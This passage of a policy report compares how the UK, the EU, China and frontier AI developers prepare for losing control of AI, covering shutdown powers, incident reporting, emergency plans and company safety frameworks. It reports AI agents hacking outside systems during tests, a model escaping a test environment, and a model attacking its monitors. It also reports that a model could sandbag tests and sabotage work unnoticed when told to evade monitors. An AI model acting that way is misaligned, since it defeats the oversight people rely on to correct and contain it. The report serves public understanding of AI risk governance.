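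The clause would still have missed some of the most important cases. An AI system counted as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. This definition excluded a model still inside its developer's laboratory and, on a literal reading, a stolen or escaped copy that serves nobody. The minister also could not have acted until a network was compromised. Neither condition is clearly met in the Friday-night example of a copy running quietly on rented computers.

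ControlAI suggests that the clause could have been the first law to define superintelligence. The word appears only in a list of topics for a report that ministers would have written every six months, where it is one label for systems that can "escape human oversight". Regular reports on that subject would have been valuable, but the definition would not have determined when anyone could use the shutdown power.

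Amendments without government support rarely succeed in the Commons. On the same day, MPs rejected an amendment on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the House of Lords without the shutdown powers. The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers there as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

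The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model was still available in another country or someone else developed it there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This objection is serious because most frontier models run largely on American computers, which a British order would not reach.

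The power could still be useful. Sobel told MPs that Greater London is the largest data centre market in Europe, so an escaped model could well end up there. If every country waited to adopt such a power because the model might be somewhere else, no country could disconnect its own machines when asked. The government also expects more of businesses than it has been willing to do itself. In August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that use AI agents to keep an emergency shutdown ready, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

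On October 19 the UK government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, and later regulations will set out the details. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, reads it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

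If that reading is right, the government has declined the power to halt but asked for the power to inspect. Inspection is the better power to start with because it can reveal a danger before a network fails. Britain would struggle to enforce it against a foreign company with no staff or customers in the country, but the largest developers have both. Smith's concern about discretion is still fair, and Parliament could address it by specifying what triggers an inspection and who reviews it.

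Under the Civil Contingencies Act, ministers can already make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law might be too slow. Those regulations could probably cover a data centre. The cyber security bill also provides for national security directions, which might apply to the data centres it regulates. Government lawyers could settle both questions now. Otherwise, ministers may spend the first hours of an emergency waiting for legal advice.

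### How the EU's AI Act defines the risk

The EU's own AI strategy, the *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, is mainly about computing power, data and skills. The EU's preparations for dangerous AI are in the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks. The risk must be able to spread widely and must significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

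Extinction would meet this definition, but so would much smaller harms. The preamble comes closer to existential risk by mentioning "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties.

The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, or ten trillion trillion. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, and can argue that the model is not dangerous. The number of calculations is a crude measure, because a better method can produce a more capable model with less computing. But a developer knows the number before training starts, so nobody has to wait for the model to behave dangerously. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

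Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

### What companies must do about loss of control

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, written for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, sets out steps for complying with Article 55. Companies that sign must always consider four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The code's list of possible causes of loss of control includes deception, self-copying and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

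For each risk, a company that signs agrees to:

1. set levels of risk in advance and state which of them it would accept
2. test the model and analyse how it could cause harm
3. go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable
4. add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, if the risk is too high
5. send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules

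This is an if-then commitment that a regulator reviews, which gives the state a role that companies' own promises do not define. The third step is the most valuable for existential risk because it applies before release. Its weakness is that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. A company under pressure could set a lenient limit, and the AI Office would have to show that the limit was unreasonable while experts disagree about the danger.

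Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission by other means that it complies.

### Reporting incidents

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of frontier models report incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines for a first report. Article 73, which lawyers often cite on incident reporting, covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, who report to national authorities.

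| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cyber security breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row covers more than the Act's definition of a serious incident, because a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers must be reported even if nobody is hurt. The five-day deadline is still too long for a fast emergency, but it is a third of the time California allows for most incidents.

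The start dates differ too. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to delay the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Such a delay would deprive Article 73 of most of its practical effect until then, but it would not postpone Article 55 or the Commission's powers to enforce it.

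### Enforcement and the research exemption

Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if it suspects a model is dangerous.

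The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% applies to any company with turnover above €500 million and equals about eleven days' revenue. A company with annual revenue of $73 billion could owe about $2.2 billion, a sum the daily fine in the American kill switch bill would take about 110 days to reach. Such a company might worry more about losing access to several hundred million European customers.

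The first real test of these powers concerns a mild form of loss of control, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents hacked outside systems during tests. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

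According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Legislators wanted to let laboratories experiment without asking permission, and an evaluation in a closed environment is an obvious example of such an experiment.

The Commission could answer in at least two ways. First, if a model was already on sale in Europe, testing it no longer comes before its release. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that breaks into someone else's computers is taking place in those conditions, whatever its designers intended. The companies could reply that this limit is meant for deliberate trials, not accidents. Both readings are arguable, and a court may have to decide between them.

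The answer matters beyond these two companies, because the most dangerous system may be one that its developer has not released. If the exemption is broad, the EU's law may apply only after the most dangerous period has passed. A company's promise under the code to stop development when a risk is unacceptable would then depend mostly on its good faith. Legislators could limit the exemption to tests that stay contained, which would protect ordinary research and give companies a reason to improve containment.

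### Do duties on companies amount to a plan?

Legal duties on AI companies are arguably the most important part of any plan for existential risk, because prevention matters most and only companies can do much of it. By that standard, the EU has done more than any government that relies on voluntary promises, and an elaborate emergency plan that did not bind developers would be worth less than the EU's rules.

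But someone has to receive the reports and act on them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws rest on the assumption that the state can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. The AI Office was built to supervise products, and the strongest order it can issue is to take a model off the European market. That would not stop the model from running in California, and it would not work against a copy that has no provider.

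Suppose the escaped copy in the Friday-night example were running in Dublin. The developer would have up to five days to tell the AI Office, which could demand information and, in time, order the developer to withdraw the original. The Irish authorities would have to disconnect the machines, using whatever powers Irish law gives them, because the Act gives the Commission no power over a data centre. If a second copy turned up in Frankfurt, German officials would need to do the same under German law. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission could not simply take over.

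*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), a joint report by the research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, calls for a European preparedness plan for artificial general intelligence, which Europe lacks. The report covers more than loss of control, since very capable AI could also change Europe's economy and its position between the United States and China. A plan that broad risks focusing mostly on competitiveness, as national strategies have done. It would be worth writing the emergency parts separately and first, because they are cheaper and less contentious.

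The European Union's *Preparedness Union Strategy* of March 2025 covers emergencies of every kind and promises an EU-wide assessment of risks and threats, along with regular exercises. Adding an AI scenario to the assessment and the exercises would not require a new law. It would make officials decide whether the AI Office, the Commission's civil protection staff or national governments should lead the response, a question the AI Act did not have to settle.

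### The six tests

| Test | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Yes, by government scientists | Partly, since the code names loss of control |
| Assessed | Partly, in scenarios without likelihoods | Mostly left to companies, model by model |
| Assigned | Partly, with a response team announced | For company duties only |
| Legal powers | General emergency law, with inspection powers proposed | Strong over models on the EU market, weak elsewhere |
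| Funded | Yes, for testing and research | Yes, for supervision |
| Rehearsed | No duty to rehearse an AI emergency | No such duty in the AI Act |

Britain passes the first test more clearly than the EU, though with a document that states it is not policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted a warning about extinction from AI in her 2023 State of the Union speech, but the EU laws and plans that followed use milder language. This difference in wording matters little in practice, because a European company that tests properly for loss of control does the same work whichever term the law uses.

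British scientists have described how a loss of control over AI might unfold across a whole country, but ministers cannot make companies show them how close their models are to causing one. The EU's AI Office can demand companies' test results but has not published an assessment of how a failure would affect the Union. The UK and the EU could share much of this information without a treaty, as long as companies' secrets stay protected.

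UK and EU funding goes mainly to understanding AI models. Britain funds the institute and outside research on making AI follow human goals. The EU's AI Office issued a tender of about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, one part of which concerns loss of control. None of this funding pays for the ability to disconnect a data centre at night or to keep hospitals running afterwards.

Unclear responsibility is the easiest failure to correct. The British response team could take responsibility if ministers give it a named head, a duty officer and authority over other departments in the first hours of an emergency. In the EU, 27 governments would first have to agree on who speaks for them, and they have less reason to hurry while the AI Office appears to be handling the subject.

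## What has China planned for?

In February 2025 China put AI on a national list of possible emergencies, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Britain, by contrast, classes AI as a chronic risk, and its risk register has no entry for an emergency caused by an AI system. But the Chinese entry is only a few words long, and most of what Chinese officials have since written about losing control of AI is guidance or commentary that doesn't legally bind companies.

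### AI in the national emergency plan

The list is part of the National Emergency Response Plan, which covers all kinds of disasters and replaced a plan nearly 20 years old. The Communist Party's Central Committee issued it jointly with the State Council, China's cabinet. *Empowering the Emergency Management System with AI* (Peking University Institute of Urban Governance, 2025) describes the joint issue as a sign of the plan's high rank. Officials have more reason to act on a plan of this rank than on a ministry's AI strategy.

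The plan includes "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In Chinese disaster work, "mass monitoring and prevention" usually means that ordinary residents watch for warning signs, such as new cracks in a hillside, and report them to specialists. Officials therefore have to organise some kind of watch for AI incidents. But residents cannot see what an unreleased model is doing inside a company, so the method is much less suited to loss of control over AI than to landslides.

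The plan doesn't define "AI security incident". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the term could cover anything from a data leak to an escaped model. The plan's formal categories don't mention AI either. They are natural disasters, accidents, public health events, and social security events such as terrorism (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). Accidents include nuclear accidents and breaches of network, data or information security. An escaped model would probably count as an accident, but officials would have to decide that during the emergency.

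The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law* (2024) could let Chinese authorities act before an AI system had hurt anyone. It defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes, or may cause, serious harm to society and needs emergency measures. During an accident, authorities can also restrict the use of equipment and close premises, probably including data centres. But because an emergency has to be sudden, the law would not cover a gradual loss of human influence.

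Zhang and colleagues take the listing as evidence that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risk. That is plausible, but their threshold for a catastrophe is dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is far below extinction.

### Rules that exist and rules that researchers propose

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, applied these phases to AI in an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

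China's emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents rate severity partly by how important the affected services and data are and how much business is lost, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). These criteria suit a chatbot that leaks its customers' records, but they could badly underrate a copy of an unreleased model running quietly on rented computers, because it has no customers and has interrupted no business.

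The table shows the main documents that apply to AI companies. Only two of them are binding law.

| Document | Legal force | Main content for AI emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding | Registration and a security assessment before public release |
| Basic security requirements, April 2025 | Recommended standard | Tests for 31 risks, such as harmful content and discrimination |
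| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance | Descriptions of weapons risks and loss of control |
| Emergency response guide, September 2025 | Guidance | Monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and response plans |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Binding | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidelines from several regulators | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |

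Registration lets Chinese regulators keep a model off the public market until it passes an assessment, a power that British and American officials lack. At present they use it mostly for purposes other than reducing existential risk. A provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. Registration is required only for services offered to the public, so a company can use an unregistered model internally.

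Chinese regulators have considered testing for long-term risks from AI. In a February 2024 draft of the security requirements, they told companies to watch for risks such as models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. The standard published in 2025 instead lists 31 risks concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

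Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators register a model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy (their term for a frontier safety framework) and the model passes tests for catastrophic risk. The policy would have to set several thresholds above the current model's abilities and state which safeguards the company will add at each one. Regulators could use a set of tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, has already developed.

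These proposals cover the first two phases, in which the researchers would also have cloud companies look for AI systems copying themselves. For the response and the rebuilding, they suggest that:

- cloud companies cut off the hardware that an escaped system needs to spread
- developers suspend internal as well as public access to a critically dangerous model
- companies and agencies investigate failures without assigning blame, and run regular table-top exercises

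None of this is in force. Using the registry would take fairly little extra work, since companies already submit documents and test results to it. But a check just before public release would come too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally. The researchers also acknowledge that their tests could miss unforeseen dangers and that companies may underreport what they find.

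### What the governance framework says about loss of control

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The 2024 version stated that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that such a system might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle of AI governance.

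An expert later explained on the cyberspace regulator's website that the principle was meant to guard against risks that threaten human survival and development. This comes close to an official statement of existential risk, but it is one expert's explanation of a non-binding document.

Some of the framework's references to loss of control are about misuse. One passage, which Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, have analysed, warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It refers to the risk that people will get dangerous knowledge from a model. Counting every use of the phrase would therefore overstate how much the framework covers AI acting on its own.

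The framework's practical value depends on whether its ideas are written into binding rules. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a move from a fixed list of risks to managing AI throughout its life cycle. Carrying this out will be difficult. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, admitted in its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (January 2026) that defences for AI were still exploratory and that traditional management methods suited it poorly.

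### A law that has not arrived

The State Council put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. IT Home's *Legislative Process for the AI Law to Speed Up* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised on July 31, 2026 to speed the law up. The commission repeated the promise on November 3. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that the country still had no unified national AI law then.

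Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of one of the agency's departments, gave the November statement. Zhou (2026), in *How to Deal with the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs*, reports its main points:

- a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, with further laws on data, computing power and algorithms
- safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems
- regular reviews, so that officials can change rules that no longer fit
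- transition periods, and "sandboxes" in which companies can try out AI under supervision
- a push for companies to disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities themselves

Life-cycle standards could matter a great deal for existential risk because they could apply before a model's release. If the new law made them binding during training and internal use, it would close the largest gap in the registration system, but Wang did not commit the government to that. The statement named lost jobs, discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on AI as harms, but did not include threats to human survival.

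China's current five-year plan also proposes exploring "triggered" supervision, according to ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). The term presumably means regulators step in when a set condition is met. This could become a state-run version of an if-then commitment if the conditions included dangerous AI abilities. Otherwise it might only mean officials leave companies alone until something goes wrong.

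### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also wrote that no single country's controls or emergency response could cope with such risks.

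*Qiushi* explains the leadership's thinking to Party members, so officials read it for signs of what they should take seriously. But an essay in it is not a law or a Party decision, and Qing Yuan's byline gives no office or title. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

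Sheehan's point about the outlet's authority holds even if policy has not changed. The passage was evidently intentional, because the journal's website published it again eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). An official who raises the possibility of extinction can now cite a Party journal instead of a Californian AI company.

The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants governments to let industry experiment but set red lines, which the essay does not specify. The essay says international cooperation should begin with easy subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief, and it does not call for slower development. It asks for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, closely following a speech that China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave in July. Xi also said that AI must always remain "under human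 control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. His instruction carries far more authority than the essay but does not mention human survival.

Other official writing has different priorities. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI's dangers without mentioning extinction. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), his main concern was the damage that deepfakes and influence operations could do to social stability, and his second was cyberattacks.

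Chinese warnings about loss of control can also serve as criticism of the United States. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong (2026) called the risk real and blamed lax American policy in *Who Takes the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website. This motive makes the warnings weaker evidence of what Beijing would require of its own companies, though the worry may still be valid.

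### Growth targets and what developers publish

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, is China's main AI programme. It promotes AI across industry, science, public services and daily life, and supports open-source models. It aims for AI agents and other new smart products to exceed 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. At the press conference where Wang promised new safety rules, another official forecast that emerging industries would double their output to over 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

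Growth and safety are compatible up to a point, since nobody wants to rely on agents that fail. But a country that runs most of its services on agents will find it much harder to switch them off, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Chinese officials have shown that they will slow adoption when they have a specific reason. In early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns, and the national cyber response team warned that the agent might misread instructions and delete emails or production data. It would take much more resolve to halt a leading Chinese model over a danger that had not yet appeared.

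Chinese developers have made safety commitments, but few have published evidence of following them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged to test their models for safety before release and throughout their use. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of them had, nor had five of the 17 signatories from other countries.

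The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a framework that other developers could copy. It sets "yellow lines", which call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on a model's release or further development. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, but it is voluntary. The danger extends to Chinese models as well as American ones. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, Reuters reported.

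### What outsiders cannot observe

Published results understate how much testing Chinese companies do. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-copying and hacking ability but did not disclose the results. Companies also give regulators security assessments that outsiders never see. If a company publishes no results, a foreign researcher cannot tell whether it ran no tests, ran them and found nothing, or found something alarming and told only the government.

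State planning is even harder to examine. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) reports that American intelligence agencies have regarded China as a "hard target" since 1949. China may have classified plans for an AI emergency and exercises to test them. Outsiders can also infer less from the lack of a published legal power in China than in a democracy, because the Party can pressure companies in many ways without a specific law. Informal power can be used quickly, but it does not settle in advance which official should use it or what evidence would justify using it.

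### The six tests

China names the risk more clearly than the United States does, but only in commentary and expert explanations. The governance framework begins to assess the risk by describing how a loss of control might unfold, but it does not estimate how likely this is or compare the damage with that of other disasters.

It is unclear from the public documents which agency would lead in an AI emergency. The cyberspace regulator supervises generative AI, TC260 writes the standards, and the planning agency speaks about legislation. Any of them could claim the lead or expect another to take it.

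China does best on legal powers. Regulators can block a model's public release, and general emergency law would give them some means to shut down equipment. But they have no published rule for inspecting or stopping a dangerous model that a company has not released. Adding one to the promised AI law would do more to reduce existential risk than another warning in *Qiushi*.

China's funding for AI emergency preparedness is impossible to judge because there is no obvious public figure for it. There is also no obvious public record of a national exercise on loss of control. China already rehearses for earthquakes, and it could use the same four phases to practise finding and disconnecting an escaped model without waiting for the new law.

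## What have AI companies prepared?

American, British and Chinese officials have no ready-made power to stop a dangerous model that its developer has not released. The developer can stop it at any time, so the companies' own plans are the closest thing to an emergency brake. Several leading developers have published which abilities they would treat as dangerous and what they would do if they found them. In August 2026 one of them, OpenAI, found signs of such an ability and slowed down. But OpenAI itself had written the rule, judged the evidence and decided how much work to stop. By then four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause.

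### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of if-then commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of the three kinds of ability the company tracks. A model that reaches the "High" threshold could make an existing danger significantly worse, so it needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could create an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

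| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
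| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Automates AI research fully, for example by making progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the results and can ask experts to investigate further. It then considers whether the safeguards would hold against a malicious user and against a model that acts harmfully on its own. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

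OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far higher than California's 50 casualties but far below extinction. OpenAI's self-improvement category comes closest to existential risk, since the company acknowledges that AI research could speed up until its staff can no longer oversee the results or keep control.

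The abilities most directly involved in a loss of control have weaker rules. OpenAI puts a model's abilities to copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources in a lower tier. It studies these abilities but sets no thresholds for them, because it thinks it does not yet understand well enough how they could cause severe harm. If they appeared, its framework's suggested response is to move them to the upper tier. A gradual loss of human influence hardly fits the scheme, because no test of a single model would detect it.

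### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's rule for Critical hacking ability, set out in its Preparedness Framework, was to "halt further development" until it had defined safeguards and security standards strict enough for such a model. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The company had announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious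 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also turned an ordinary user account into full control of an operating system.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring the rest. It had already been tightening security since its other models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28, but continued smaller-scale training and testing.

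Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. Read literally, it required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until the new standards were complete, and OpenAI was still defining and introducing them in August. OpenAI could answer that it had only failed to rule out the ability at that stage, and that it had strong safeguards by the time it declared the threshold crossed. The missed update to the framework is harder to excuse. OpenAI announced a revision on August 18, eleven days after its warning about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing document dates from 2023.

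Before release, OpenAI tested its safeguards against both dangers. In a test that used tricks to seek forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other filters and account monitoring were left to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. For the second danger, it ran a simulation where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

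OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, but they are still a serious problem for any framework that depends on testing, because a model that can deliberately score poorly can stay below the framework's thresholds. OpenAI allows for this in its own framework by telling evaluators to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability, but that estimate is partly guesswork.

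Astra is good evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI delayed valuable work, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. But OpenAI still sold a model that had reached its highest danger level, after judging for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise to stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic matched levels of ability with required safeguards and committed to pause if it could not have the safeguards ready in time. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic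 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as an improvement in transparency and accountability. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and adds recommendations for the whole industry. These measures let outsiders see more of the company's reasoning but do not oblige it to stop. The policy has also changed quickly, and Anthropic had listed three further versions by the end of May.

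The argument for dropping the promise is that if a careful company paused, a less careful one would take the lead and might produce the same dangerous model a few months later with less testing. That worry is reasonable, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop is only needed when a company has a strong reason to continue, and competition is the main one. If each company will pause only when its rivals do, they can all continue even if each sincerely prefers to stop.

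OpenAI also has a competitor clause, under which it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are better than none, but under the last one OpenAI's standard could fall almost to that of the least careful developer with a comparable model.

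Laws that hold companies to their published promises may have made vague promises more attractive. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing a new coding model, a possible violation of California's SB 53. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The easiest way for a company to avoid such accusations is to promise less. A law can prevent that by specifying the least that companies must promise, as the EU's code does in part by naming the risks they must consider.

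Companies can still pause without having promised to. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning after their models misbehaved in 2026. For an emergency planner, though, a pause at the discretion of a company's leaders is much less useful than one with a known trigger.

### Who makes the decision at OpenAI

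A framework also needs people willing to deliver bad news. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, just before the warning about Astra. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays the report and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

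Both accounts describe specialists who each cover one subject, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Placing specialists close to the engineers helps because a separate risk team can write warnings that nobody building the model reads. But the specialists may then depend on colleagues who want to ship the product. Somebody also has to notice dangers that combine two subjects, such as a model that hacks in order to copy itself.

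OpenAI's response to Astra shows that the company could still act after the reorganisation, but TNW notes that OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives. For OpenAI, the index recommends removing the leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

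### Grades from outside

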